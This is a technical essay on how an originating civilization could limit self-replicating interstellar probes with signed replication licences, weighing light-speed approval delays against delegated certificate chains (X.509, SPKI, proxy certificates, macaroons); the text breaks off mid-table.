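# Delegating signing authority to distant self-replicating probes

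## Self-replicating probes and signed permission to copy

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build copies of itself from raw material at its destination. The copies travel on to further stars and do the same, so a civilization could explore a large part of the Galaxy by building only the first few machines itself. Self-replication also makes the probes hard to stop. One conceivable safeguard is a rule, built into every probe, that it may make a copy only when it holds a permission with a valid digital signature. The civilization that launched the first probes (the origin) would issue those permissions. Signals between stars take years or longer, so the origin would probably have to let some distant machines sign on its behalf. Delegation here means giving a machine a key whose signatures count, within limits, as the origin's own.

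### How a machine can copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Suppose a machine builds whatever a list of instructions describes. To copy itself completely it would also have to make a new list, and a list that contained a full description of itself would never end. Von Neumann escaped the regress by using one list in two ways. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, write the scheme with two machines and a set of instructions. In simplified notation, with a copier A, a constructor B, and a tape I that describes A and B but not itself:

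I + A → I

I + B → A + B

The arrow means "creates". The copier duplicates the tape without following its instructions, and the constructor follows them to build a new copier and a new constructor. The result is a second set of all three parts. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes the machine in von Neumann's simplest example as a box of 80 by 400 cells on a grid, with the tape as a tail 150,000 cells long.

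A fault in the constructor's hardware may harm only one machine and its products, whereas a fault in the tape can pass to every descendant. But the tape is plain data, so a machine can compare or fingerprint it before building anything, and signed permission depends on this ability.

Michael Arbib, a computer scientist, suggested in 1974 that self-replicating machines might travel between the stars, and asked in the same passage, "What if they start to mutate?" In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) credit him with the first such proposal in the scientific literature, though *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of the field, traces self-reproducing spacecraft back to J. D. Bernal in 1929. Freitas and Merkle consider the popular name "von Neumann probe" a misnomer because they find no evidence that von Neumann ever wrote about interstellar travel.

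Robert Freitas made the first engineering estimate for a self-replicating probe. He enlarged Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed fusion-powered flyby of Barnard's Star, so that the craft could stop at its destination. His probe has a mass of about 10.7 million tonnes at launch, most of it fuel, and cruises at 12 per cent of the speed of light. On arrival it lands a 443-tonne "seed" on a moon of a giant planet. Over some 500 years the seed grows into a factory, which then builds one new probe every 500 years. Freitas put a full generation at roughly a thousand years. At that pace, a probe would rarely need permission to copy, and a machine could spend a decade checking each permission without losing much.

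### The dispute over runaway copying

In 1980, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler used self-replicating probes to argue that no extraterrestrial species engages in interstellar communication. He reasoned that any such species would eventually develop these probes, and that we would see them if it had. Each star system would supply the material for the next generation, so the cost to the home world would stay small and the probes would spread through the Galaxy in a time much shorter than its age. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for filling the Galaxy. Tipler also assumed that the owners would keep some influence over their probes, writing that a probe "can be instructed by radio to make the latest devices" after it arrives.

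Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilization would never build self-replicating probes. As Wiley reports their case, a mutation might free some probes from every reasonable limit on their numbers, or turn them against the home world, and the unrestrained lineage would convert the matter of the Galaxy into more probes. Even a single escaped lineage worried them because thirty-seven doublings turn one probe into about 137 billion, more than the 100 billion stars that Wiley assumes for the Galaxy. In 1982, according to the digest in Science Frontiers, readers of *Physics Today* had raised the related fear that radiation in space could alter a probe's programs and therefore its objectives.

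Tipler had already conceded the danger of mutation in his 1980 paper, but he argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan restrictions on faulty copying in advance. Wiley imagines restrictions so deep in the design that a mutated probe never starts working, and remarks that "a simple checksum might suffice". He also compares copying probes to cell division. Exploring the Galaxy takes about 100 billion acts of copying, while a human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, a hundred thousand times as many, and many people never develop a malignancy. He infers that, even before any careful engineering, the risk of a "cancer" among probes across the whole Galaxy is about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk.

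That inference is weaker than it looks because it assumes a probe factory would go wrong about as rarely as a dividing cell does, and nobody has built such a factory to test this. It also leaves out the stakes, since a runaway lineage of probes has no host whose death would end it, as a tumour does. Wiley is more persuasive on why the two camps misunderstand each other. Sagan and Newman had in mind a machine not much cleverer than present spacecraft, with replication recklessly added. Tipler's side pictured a machine at least as intelligent as its makers, which would notice if one of its offspring was defective.

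Later writers have questioned whether the runaway would happen at all. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand argued in 2005 that mutant probes would prey on the others and so slow the expansion. Wiley answers that predators can hardly catch prey that flees outward at the same top speed. Others expect the machines to fail after a certain number of generations. Ashworth set out to re-examine their claims in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (2022). Alex Ellery, an engineer who works on self-replicating machines for the Moon, judges in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) that the original debate had no clear winner.

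For anyone who intends to build probes, the main question is whether a restriction on copying can hold through billions of copyings. Wiley's checksum, a short number computed from a file, exposes accidental damage because a damaged file no longer matches its checksum. But it doesn't protect against deliberate changes, because anyone can compute a checksum. A party that rewrites the blueprint can attach a new one, and the altered version will pass the machine's check.

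### Published ways to limit copying

The best-known control is the broadcast architecture, in which the replicating machines carry no blueprint. A transmitter sends the building instructions step by step, and the machines follow each one as it arrives. Freitas and Merkle compare them to ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins on instructions from the nucleus and stop if the messages are blocked. Most classic designs, including von Neumann's machines and the lunar factories that NASA studied in 1980, keep a full set of plans on board, as do all living cells. According to Freitas and Merkle, though, the NASA study itself observed that manufacturing systems in general need not do so.

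Broadcasting construction instructions suits a replicator on the Moon or elsewhere in the solar system. For a probe at another star, the sender would have to transmit the entire programme across light years and could not correct a failed step until years after it happened. Anyone with a suitable antenna could also record the transmission and play it back to the machines, unless they could verify who was sending their instructions.

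In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) proposed a control that needs no contact with home. It is modeled on the telomere, a stretch of DNA at the end of a chromosome that gets shorter each time a cell divides and so limits human cells to about 50 divisions. Ellery's machine stores its instructions in magnetic core memory, an old, radiation-resistant technology that keeps each bit in a small magnetized ring. A tail of blank memory cells feeds into the instructions. Before the machine copies itself, it physically removes one cell from its tail. It then assembles blank memory for the child, with a tail of the same reduced length, and copies the instructions across. Copying ends when the tail is gone. Ellery prefers physical removal to a software counter because he considers it more robust. By his figures, a tail of 13 cells would cap the population at about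 1.5 million if every machine builds two offspring per generation.

Allowing two offspring per generation is also the design's weak point. A machine that makes one child needs only the tail, but one that makes a second child with an identical tail needs another counter, such as a toggle switch, to track how many children it has made in the current round. If the switch sticks, the machine can keep copying without limit, which Ellery likens to cancer. His last defence is a virus stored in the machine's memory, which activates when a third child is being made and wrecks the networks that control the machine.

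Nanotechnology has another set of controls, the Foresight Guidelines, which a group including Freitas and Merkle drafted around 2000. They recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error turns the whole blueprint into nonsense. Freitas and Merkle's list of the guidelines also includes audit trails, built-in termination dates, and dependence on broadcasts or on "vitamins", meaning parts or substances that the machine cannot find in nature. The first development principle is that replicators must be unable to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. An interstellar probe breaks that principle by design, since it has to replicate in untouched planetary systems. Before the counter, Ellery had studied two safeguards, error-correcting codes for the blueprint and a kill switch that cuts off centralized supplies. He notes that only the codes would still apply to an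 interstellar probe, because the kill switch cannot reach it.

Another proposal resembles a licence. *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (Sitaker, 2016), an informal list, suggests that a person should perform one essential step by hand, such as fitting a fuse that activates the finished robot. Nobody can do this at another star, but a signature serves a similar purpose using information, which travels at the speed of light and which the receiving machine can check.

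### Signatures and the replication licence

A digital signature is a number that a signer makes with a private key and attaches to a message. The signer generates the private key together with a linked public key, keeps the private key secret, and gives the public key to everyone who may need it to check signatures.

To permit one copy, the origin writes a message such as "child number 7, design hash H, may be built", signs it with its private key, and sends the message and signature together. The design hash is a fingerprint of the instruction tape. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing a single symbol of the file changes the fingerprint, for all practical purposes.

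A small example of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how signing works. Suppose the public key is the pair 3233 and 17, and the private key is 2753. The origin hashes its message and gets, say, 2790. It raises 2790 to the power 2753 and divides by 3233, and the remainder, 65, is the signature. The probe, which knows only the public key, raises 65 to the power 17, divides by 3233, and gets the remainder 2790. It then hashes the message itself, also gets 2790, and accepts. If someone had changed the 7 in the message to an 8, the message would hash to a different number and the check would fail. A forger needs 2753, which is easy to work out from 53 and 61, the factors of 3233. Real keys use numbers of six hundred digits or more, which nobody knows how to factor in any reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and real schemes add precautions that this example leaves out.

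A replication licence is a signed statement of this kind that permits building or operating one named copy of a probe. The verifier is the part of a machine that checks a licence, and the authority behind it, before the machine acts. In the example, the verifier tests the signature, hashes the tape on board and compares the result with H before it lets the constructor start. It must also record that it has used number 7, because anyone can duplicate a licence file. The root key is the origin's private signing key. Every probe leaves the origin with the matching public key, which is not secret, so the verifier can check a licence without contacting the origin.

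A licence is tiny compared with the instructions that the broadcast architecture transmits, and the blueprint can stay on board. Licensing is also more flexible than Ellery's counter, whose limit the builders fix before launch, because an origin that learns of a design fault can stop issuing licences for that design. However, the counter contains no secret to steal. Encryption, as in the Foresight Guidelines, hides a blueprint and can garble a damaged one, but a machine that can decrypt its blueprint once can do so again for every further copy without anyone's consent.

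None of these proposals makes copying depend on a signature. We know of no published design for signed replication licences, although one may exist. The scheme therefore has to draw on self-replication research for the machines, space networking for handling keys across long delays, and cryptography for the signatures.

The scheme also assumes that the root key is safe at home and that every machine checks for a valid signature before copying itself. If a thief or a rebel faction held the root key, they could license whatever they liked, and no arrangement among the probes would help. A probe whose verifier has failed, or a machine that another party built without one, can copy itself without a licence.

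## Why the origin cannot approve each copy as it is made

The simplest licensing scheme keeps every signing key at the origin. A probe that reaches a new star sends the origin a request, the origin examines the request and signs a licence, and the probe makes its copy once the licence arrives. Nobody could steal a signing key from a probe, because no probe would carry one.

No signal travels faster than light, so a probe that asks the origin to approve a copy must wait at least two years for every light year between them. The probe can't send the request until it has a copy to make, and it stands idle until the answer comes. The origin wants its probes to spread faster than that would allow, so something closer to them has to sign on its behalf.

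The speed of light limit is the only part of this argument that is a law of physics. A probe's design determines whether it must sit idle while it waits for approval, and how much centuries of idleness matter depends on the origin's goals.

### The cost of waiting at every stop

A probe d light years from home must wait 2d years for a reply to any question it sends there. The wait is 8.5 years at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun at 4.25 light years, 200 years at 100 light years, and 2,000 years at 1,000 light years. At 50,000 light years, about half the width of the Galaxy, it is 100,000 years.

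Self-replicating probes travel in short hops, and under central approval they would have to send a new request and wait for a reply at every stop. A single wait is short compared with the whole flight. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes 10,000 years to cover 1,000 light years, while a message takes 2,000 years to go there and back. But the probes would have to wait many times along the way.

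Suppose that each hop is 10 light years, that the probes fly at a tenth of light speed, and that a copy takes 500 years to build. Ellery also assumes 100-year flights at this speed, and Freitas allowed his finished factory 500 years to build one probe. The arithmetic for this example and its variations is ours.

Each hop takes 100 years of flight and 500 years of building. If h is the length of a hop, stop number k lies kh light years from home, and the probe there waits 2kh years for its licence. Over n stops the waits add up to

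2h(1 + 2 + … + n) = h·n(n + 1) years.

A line of probes that reaches 1,000 light years has made 100 stops. It has spent 60,000 years on travel and building and another 101,000 years waiting for approval. At 50,000 light years, after 5,000 stops, it has spent 3 million years on travel and building and 250 million years waiting. The total waiting time grows roughly with the square of the distance because the waits become both more numerous and longer. Near home, the line takes a little over 600 years to advance 10 light years. The same step takes 2,600 years at 1,000 light years and 100,600 years at 50,000 light years.

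### Sending the request early

These totals assume that the factory does nothing until the licence arrives. It could instead send the request on the day it starts building, and wait for the reply during the 500 years of work. Within 250 light years, the reply would arrive before the copy was ready, so there would be no delay. Over 1,000 light years, the first 25 stops would lose no time and the other 75 would lose a total of 57,000 years, a little over half the original figure. Over 50,000 light years, the early request would hardly reduce the delay, which would still total about 248 million years.

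Building during the exchange is less safe because the licence can no longer control construction, only whether the finished copy may start up. For a while, a complete but unlicensed probe sits next to the factory with a single lock keeping it from working. If the origin refuses the licence, the factory has to take the probe apart.

In Freitas's design, the seed spends 500 years growing into a factory before work on a new probe begins. If it requested a licence to build on landing, the reply would arrive in time anywhere within 250 light years of the origin, and no unlicensed probe would ever exist. If the origin required only a licence to operate, the request and reply could take the full 1,000 years between landing and launch, so the origin could approve probes up to 500 light years away without delaying the launch. The probe would already have a transmitter, because Freitas expected its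 on-board computers to send status reports home.

Freitas also considered keeping a factory running for up to 5,000 years, long enough to launch nine probes. It could request all nine licences on landing. At a distant star, the wait would delay the first probe, but licences for the later ones would often arrive before the factory was ready to build them. Waiting therefore slows the advance of the frontier much more than production behind it.

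All of this depends on the probe taking a long time to build each copy. Ellery expects a probe to copy itself within "a few years at most", which leaves it almost no work to do during the exchange with the origin. The table compares three build times for the same 10-light-year hops, with the request sent as early as each build allows.

| Time from request to finished copy | Distance within which waiting costs nothing | Travel and building over 1,000 light years | Additional waiting over 1,000 light years |
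|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, in line with Ellery | 1.5 light years | 10,300 years | 100,700 years |
| 500 years, as in the example | 250 light years | 60,000 years | 57,000 years |
| 1,000 years, as in Freitas | 500 light years | 110,000 years | 25,500 years |

A probe that takes three years to build a copy would lose only five and a half years waiting for approval at Proxima Centauri, after a flight of more than forty. Over 1,000 light years, it would spend about ten times as long waiting as on everything else.

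Such a short build time may be unrealistic. *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) lists semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors among the parts that are hardest to make away from Earth. Even wire insulation is a problem, since nearly all of it on Earth is organic polymer from the petrochemical industry, and the glass and ceramic substitutes are brittle and need different machinery. A semiconductor plant draws on tens of thousands of specialized inputs. A probe that had to recreate those industries from rock might never succeed, and if it did, it would probably take so long that an exchange with home would be short by comparison.

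Slow flight has the same effect as slow building. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) simulates probes that gather matter between the stars and build their copies on the way, so copying adds no time to the journey. Under engine power alone, these probes fly at about the speed of Voyager 1, or 0.003% of the speed of light. At that speed, a flight of one parsec (3.26 light years), roughly the spacing of the stars in the model, takes about 109,000 years. A probe that sent its request on departure would have its licence before arrival even at 50,000 light years from home, so the origin could approve every copy in half the Galaxy without delaying any of them.

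Longer hops would also reduce the total wait, because they require fewer requests. Ellery calculates that 24 generations would produce 424 billion probes if each probe made two offspring per generation. If a lineage also covered 50,000 light years in 24 equal hops, it would spend 1.25 million years waiting for approval and about 512,000 years flying and building. The wait would be one two-hundredth of the 250 million years required with short hops. But every probe would have to survive a flight of nearly 21,000 years, and Centauri Dreams lists ageing in transit among the reasons to doubt that a probe would arrive in working order.

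### Who could afford to wait

"Cannot" is therefore too strong unless the origin wants to fill the Galaxy quickly. Published estimates for filling the Galaxy run up to 300 million years, and even the worst case in the example takes about 253 million years to cover 50,000 light years. Nicholson and Forgan extrapolate from their simulations to estimate about 100 million years for probes under engine power and 10 million for probes that gain speed by swinging past stars. A civilization willing to accept the slower estimates might also accept the wait for approvals.

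The origin would, however, have to survive and keep listening. Wiley describes self-replicating probes as practically immune to the death of the society that built them, since they can continue the mission without it. Central approval would remove that immunity, because if the origin died out, copying would stop at each star once the last licences had arrived. Anyone who shares Sagan and Newman's fear of runaway probes might consider this the scheme's best feature, but it would defeat the purpose for a civilization that sent out probes so that something of it would survive.

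The number of requests alone would not prevent the origin from approving each copy. Wiley estimates that the probes would make 100 billion copies, one for each star, and considers this correct to within a factor of ten. Spread over 3 million years, that averages about 33,000 requests a year, or 91 a day. Requests would bunch together later in the mission, when the frontier is longest, but an ordinary computer can make thousands of signatures a second. Examining each request would take longer than signing it, but a modest office could still keep up. The origin would also need powerful transmitters and very sensitive receivers, which may well cost more than processing the requests.

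### Decisions on old information

Even when no probe stands idle, delay forces the origin to rely on old information. A request from d light years away describes the factory as it was d years earlier, and by the time the licence arrives, that description is 2d years old. At 200 light years, well inside the free zone of the example, the factory would act on an approval based on its condition 400 years earlier. In those 400 years, radiation could damage the factory or another party could capture it.

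The origin also depends on the requesting machine for nearly everything it knows about the request, so a captured probe could falsely report that all was well. A signer in the same planetary system could inspect the factory, or at least compare the probe's report with what other machines nearby had observed.

The origin also cannot quickly revoke a decision. If it discovers a fault in the design and stops signing at once, the licences it signed over the past 500 years for a star 500 light years away will still be on their way, and no cancellation can overtake them. Central approval keeps the key safe and the decision at home, but the origin always decides using out-of-date information about distant probes.

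Nicholson and Forgan faced a related problem when they modelled how probes choose their next star. They gave every probe instant knowledge of where all the others had been and were going, which they admit is unrealistic because information can't travel faster than light. They suggest that probes could instead leave a data box at each star they visit, with a record of their travels. Later arrivals would compare that record with their own and update both. Arriving probes could use the records immediately, and nobody would have to keep a central list of visited stars.

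### Signing licences in advance

The origin could avoid the delay by signing licences before launch and sending them with the first probes. The reasoning here is our own and depends on what such a licence would contain.

A licence should identify its copy so that no other machine can use it, and the copy's public key is a good identifier. In a careful design, each new probe generates its key pair inside its own hardware, so the private key has never existed anywhere else. A parent that asks the origin for a licence can build this small piece of hardware first and include the public key in its request. But the origin can't sign a licence at launch for a probe that will be built 3,000 years later, because the probe's key doesn't exist yet.

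Instead of sending the signing key, the origin could sign a thousand licences of the form "the holder may build one copy of design H, serial number 412". Even if every verifier records the numbers it has used, two probes at stars 20 light years apart can both use duplicates of number 412, and neither can learn about the other for 20 years. If each parent gives the whole set to each of its children, the limit of a thousand copies applies to each probe rather than to the whole population.

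Alternatively, the origin could generate key pairs for all future probes and send them out with finished licences. Storage is not a major obstacle. A compact key pair and a signature fit in 128 bytes, so 100 billion sets would fill 12.8 terabytes, about eleven times the capacity of one of the six blueprint memories in Freitas's probe. But the first probes would then carry the private keys of all their descendants, and anyone who captured one could build that probe's entire line with valid licences. A captured delegated key would be dangerous for much the same reason.

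A better choice is to tie each licence to a star. The stars already exist, so the origin can sign licences in advance, each allowing one factory at star S to build two probes of design H. A copied licence is useless at any other star, provided the verifier knows its own location. The verifier could work this out from the stars around it, although a party that controlled its sensors could feed it false images of the sky. Within one planetary system, a probe that lost its record of used licences could also use the same licence twice.

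Despite these weaknesses, star-by-star licences are a serious alternative to delegation if the origin is willing to settle the whole plan before launch. They suit a mission that treats every star the same way, but work less well if the origin wants later decisions to reflect what the probes find, or if a design fault comes to light after the licences have left. The origin could still broadcast a cancellation, but the message would take a thousand years to reach a probe 1,000 light years away, which would keep using its old licences until then.

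Probes could also send their requests several generations ahead. In the worked example, a copy at 1,000 light years gets its licence in time if its ancestor three stops back sent the request when that ancestor began building. For a copy at 50,000 light years, the ancestor must be 164 stops back, and the request must leave about 98,000 years before the descendant's construction begins. Such a request can't include the descendant's key or describe the factory that will build it, and even the descendant's destination may be unknown. With nothing specific to examine, the origin could decide only whether to allow more copies in general, which it could have done before the first launch.

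### Evidence from the solar system

Space engineers face a small version of this choice. *KeySpace* (Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues, 2024) simulates a network that joins Earth, the Moon and Mars. In the simulation, Earth has 256 ground stations and 66 satellites arranged like the Iridium telephone constellation. Mars also has 66 satellites but only 12 ground stations, and the Moon has 8 satellites and 12 ground stations. Three more stations, modelled on NASA's Deep Space Network, connect Earth to relay satellites at the Moon and Mars. These links sometimes drop, so the team ran the simulation from four starting times to cover every combination of working and broken links.

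In the simulation, ground stations sent one another signed messages, each with a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to the sender. Before accepting a message, the receiving station used the Online Certificate Status Protocol, a standard internet procedure, to check with an authority whether the certificate was still valid. The team compared a single authority on Earth with a separate authority for each network segment, all subordinate to a root authority on Earth.

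With the central authority, the check added 115.8 seconds on average to the delivery of a message. With local authorities it added 4.85 seconds, slightly less than the 5.78 seconds the same check added in a network confined to Earth. Local authorities helped much less in a separate test on a loose federation of 98 small satellites in Earth orbit, where they cut the added time from 129.2 to 116.1 seconds. Those satellites contact one another only briefly, and moving the authority closer doesn't shorten the wait for the next contact.

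Smailes and colleagues conclude that a central authority is infeasible between planets, and say the network dropped a large number of messages. Their table of results doesn't support this for the standard protocol, under which the central authority was slow but had a delivery rate of 100 per cent. They also allow that users with high security needs may prefer central control despite the delay, and a patient origin is such a user.

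A delay matters only in proportion to the length of the job, so the Mars result does not show that a probe at another star has a greater need for a local authority. On Mars, messages took 408 seconds on average with the central authority, and the check accounted for more than a quarter of that time. A factory that needs 500 years to build a probe loses nothing to a 200-year exchange with home. In that respect, a slow builder 100 light years away can wait for an answer more easily than a ground station on Mars can.

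The simulated authorities also had a narrower task than licensing. They confirmed that existing certificates were still valid. A wrong answer would have let through a false message in a network of fixed size, whereas a wrongly issued replication licence adds a machine that can make others.

Earth still supervises the local authorities around Mars. The root authority informs them whenever it cancels a certificate, and in the worst case without jamming, the whole network was safe from the cancelled key within 1,439 seconds, or about 24 minutes. But a local signer 1,000 light years from home would keep following its old instructions for 1,000 years after the origin changed them. The first probes it licensed during that time could reach other stars and build copies of their own before the new instructions arrived.

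## How a chain of certificates carries the origin's authority outward

A distant signer needs something that other probes will accept in place of the origin's signature. The crudest option is to give the signer a copy of the root key. The signer could then approve anything the origin could, and no verifier could tell which of them had signed. If the copy leaked, the origin would have to abandon the root key and every licence that depends on it.

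A replication licence carries far less power, because the machine that receives it can't use it to permit anything else.

In delegation, the distant signer generates its own key pair, and the origin signs a certificate stating that the new key may sign licences within certain limits. The new private key is now a delegated key, and the root key stays at the origin. If the limits allow, the signer can certify further keys in the same way, which is called sub-delegation. The certificates then form a chain from the root key to the last licence.

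Web browsers check chains like this whenever they open a secure page. Most certificates on Earth follow the X.509 format, and *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) defines the version used on the internet. A yes-or-no field in that format separates a delegation from a licence. If the field is set to "yes", the holder can sign certificates for other keys. If it is "no" or missing, verifiers must ignore any certificate the holder signs.

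### From the root key to a child

Suppose the origin sends out a regional station, R, to oversee the probes around a group of stars. Before launch, R generates a key pair inside its signing module, the protected hardware that stores a private key and signs with it. The origin inspects R and signs its certificate while R is still at home, so this link involves no delay. Centuries later, a probe, P, starts work in the region. P generates a key pair in its own module and sends the public key to R, which signs a certificate for it.

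To make a child C, the parent P first builds C's signing module, then signs a certificate containing the module's public key, the design hash, the star and a child number. This certificate is C's replication licence.

| Machine | Who generates its key pair | Who signs its certificate | What its key may sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The origin, at home | Nobody | Certificates for regional stations |
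| Station R | R, before launch | The origin | Certificates for probes in its region |
| Probe P | P, in its signing module | R | Licences for its children |
| Child C | C's signing module, which P builds first | P | No licences, unless P's limits let it pass on that right |

*X.509 Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, 2004) describes the same exchange between computers on Earth. The machine receiving authority generates the keys and sends a request over a protected channel, and the other machine signs it and sends it back. Neither machine sends the other its private key.

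The finished child carries its own private key, the root public key and all three certificates. It can prove that it has a licence without contacting R or P, because a verifier could still check their signatures even if both had been destroyed a thousand years earlier.

### What the verifier checks

The verifier starts with the root public key and works outward, one certificate at a time. Steps 1 to 7 below condense Cooper's procedure, and we added step 8 for probes.

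1. Take the root public key as the current key and the origin as the current signer. Set the remaining depth to the number of certificates in the chain.
2. Read the next certificate and check its signature with the current key.
3. Check that the certificate names the current signer as its issuer, that today's date falls within its validity period, and that the signer has not revoked it.
4. Check that the holder's name lies within the permitted names. Reject the certificate if it contains a limit marked "critical" that the verifier can't interpret.
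5. If this is the last certificate, go to step 8. Otherwise, check that it allows its holder to certify keys and that the remaining depth is above zero. Subtract one from the depth, and reduce it further if the certificate sets a lower limit.
6. Remove from the permitted names any that this certificate does not also permit.
7. Take the holder's public key as the current key and the holder as the current signer, and return to step 2.
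8. Compare the licence with the job. The design hash must match the instruction tape, the star must be the right one, and the child number must be unused. Record the number and let the constructor start.

If any check fails, the verifier rejects the whole chain. Each signature covers everything in its certificate, including the limits, so P can't relax the limits R set for it without detection.

Suppose the origin allows one further signer below R, and R allows none below P. The chain has three certificates, so the depth starts at three. After R's certificate it drops to two, and the limit in that certificate reduces it to one. After P's certificate it is zero. C's certificate still passes, because the verifier tests the depth only at certificates that have others below them. If C signed a certificate for a child, the verifier would test the depth at C's certificate, find zero, and reject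 the chain.

### How certificates express limits

The depth limit, which X.509 calls a path length constraint, resembles the tail of memory cells in Ellery's self-replicating machine. If every probe signs for its own children, each generation uses up one link, and the lineage ends when none are left.

The designers of SPKI, a rival format from the 1990s that grants permissions directly to keys, considered a depth limit and dropped it. Ellison (1999) reports in *SPKI Certificate Theory* that they split into three camps. Some wanted no control over delegation, since a holder who may not delegate can still lend out its private key or sign whatever others send it. Others wanted a number, to stop permissions from spreading too far. The group settled on the third option, a yes-or-no field for whether the holder may delegate. They argued that nobody could predict the right depth, because a user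 might always need one more level, such as a temporary key for a laptop. They also noted that a depth limit does not limit the number of keys at each level.

Their first argument is weaker for probes, because the origin can estimate from its mission plan how many generations it needs. It would have to allow some spare links, since a probe that replaces a broken signing module needs a certificate for the new key. X.509 doesn't count such renewals, provided the holder certifies the new key under its existing name. That exemption would be risky here, because a parent could give its own name to a child, and the lineage could then grow without using up any depth. A probe's verifier should therefore count every link, including renewals.

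A key that may sign for only one generation can still license a million children in that generation. The origin would need a separate copy budget to limit the total number of copies that a key and all the keys below it may license. X.509 has no standard field for this, but it lets any community add its own fields and mark them critical. An older probe would refuse a licence containing a critical field it didn't recognise, whereas it might ignore an unfamiliar ordinary field. The origin therefore can't introduce a new kind of critical limit without shutting out every probe whose software predates it.

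Name constraints restrict who may receive a certificate. Names in X.509 have levels, like a postal address, so R's certificate could permit only names that begin with "region 7". If R then limits P to "region 7, star 412", a licence that P signs for star 500 will fail. The verifier accepts only names that every certificate so far in the chain permits, so no holder can add to the range it received. Under Cooper's rules, however, a constraint on one type of name has no effect on a certificate that contains no name of that type. The rules allow applications to require a particular type of name, and a probe's verifier would have to do this to close the gap.

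Validity dates are the limit least suited to interstellar distances. X.509 writes years with four digits and reserves the last second of the year 9999 for certificates with no definite end. If probes take 600 years to advance 10 light years, as in the earlier example, a lineage launched in 2100 would have covered only about 130 light years by the end of 9999. A longer year field would fix that, but a chain is also valid only while every certificate in it is valid. To cover a lineage that takes 60,000 years to reach 1,000 light years, the origin's first certificate would have to last 60,000 years, or the origin would have to keep broadcasting renewals. Cooper also lets a verifier check a chain as of a past date, such as the day the parent signed the licence. That would keep old licences usable, but a signer whose certificate had expired could backdate new ones.

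The verifier also needs to know the current date. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe's clock runs about half a per cent slower than clocks at home, so it falls 50 years behind during 10,000 years of flight. The probe can correct for this, but if its clock fails or somebody resets it, the dates in a certificate no longer limit when it can be used.

Revocation depends on updates from the issuer. If a verifier following Cooper's procedure has no usable list of revoked certificates, the result is "undetermined", and the application must decide what to do. SPKI is stricter: a certificate that depends on a revocation list can't be used without a list that covers the current date, because otherwise an attacker could keep a revoked key in use by blocking new lists. For a probe 1,000 light years away, a list covering the years 5000 to 5100 would have to leave the origin by the year 4000. If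 the lists stopped arriving, the copying would stop too, so the probes would depend on the origin's survival much as they do under central approval.

### Narrowing authority without asking

A delegated key saves the most time when its holder can pass on part of its authority without asking anyone. Tuecke's proxy certificates came from grid computing, in which research institutions share their machines. In his example, an engineer wants a file transfer service to move his files overnight while he is offline, but doesn't want to give it all his rights. An ordinary X.509 user can't certify other keys, so Tuecke added a certificate that a user can sign alone. It can limit how long the proxy lasts, how many further proxies may follow it and what they may do.

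The proxy receives only the rights that Steve both holds and chooses to pass on. If Steve may use files A and B, and he writes a proxy for files A and C, the service can use only A, because he left out B and has no right to C. A separate authority could still grant the service its own right to file D. The verifier must be able to interpret every policy in the chain before it grants an inherited right. Tuecke's profile has no mechanism for revoking a proxy certificate, which matters little for an overnight job but would matter a great deal for a 500-year one.

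SPKI applies the overlap rule to whole chains. It reduces each certificate to five items: the issuer, the key that receives the permission, whether that key may delegate, the permission, and the dates. Suppose the origin lets R license designs H and J between the years 3000 and 6000, and allows R to delegate. R then certifies P for designs H and L between 4000 and 7000. A verifier can merge the two certificates into a single statement that P may license design H between 4000 and 6000. R's mention of design L has no effect, because R had no authority over it.

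Ellison shows how little a verifier has to store by imagining a firewall for a US military network whose only entry gives the Secretary of Defense the right to delegate access. Certificates then pass narrower rights down the ranks until an enlisted man may use one protocol. The firewall needs no list of users and could fit in a sealed handheld unit. A probe's verifier could be just as small, with the root public key as its only entry.

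Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let anyone who holds a permission add restrictions to it. A server computes a short code from a secret key and the text of a permission. To add a restriction, such as "only until Friday", the holder computes a new code from the added words, using the existing code as the key, and then discards the old code. Whoever receives the result can add more restrictions but can't remove any, since that would mean working backward to an earlier code.

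Checking a macaroon requires the secret key that created it. If every probe carried that key, anyone who opened one could create unlimited permissions. Macaroons are therefore a poor way to carry authority between stars, though they could still be useful inside a single probe, between a signing module and the machinery it controls.

| Format | Who can pass on narrower authority without asking the issuer | What the verifier must hold |
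|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X.509 certificate | Only a holder whose certificate lets it certify keys | A public key |
| Proxy certificate | Any user, and any proxy whose depth limit allows it | A public key |
| SPKI certificate | Any holder with permission to delegate | A public key |
| Macaroon | Any holder | The secret key that created it |

If R found dangerous radiation around one of its stars, it could immediately issue certificates that exclude that star. None of the formats lets a holder widen its own authority, so R would still have to ask the origin before licensing a new design.

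### Whether the length of the chain matters

A chain grows by one certificate each time a generation signs for the next, and the signatures may have to be large. A big enough quantum computer could break RSA and the compact schemes that now protect most internet traffic, so a root public key that must stay safe for thousands of years needs a signature scheme designed to resist such attacks. The US standards agency NIST published two in 2024. ML-DSA, in the standard FIPS 204, relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA, in FIPS 205, relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for longer.

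Each link needs one public key and one signature. The table gives the sizes of two chains. One has 24 links, the number of generations it takes Ellery's probes to pass 400 billion. The other has 5,000 links, enough to cover 50,000 light years in hops of 10 light years.

| Signature scheme | Public key | Signature | 24 links | 5,000 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
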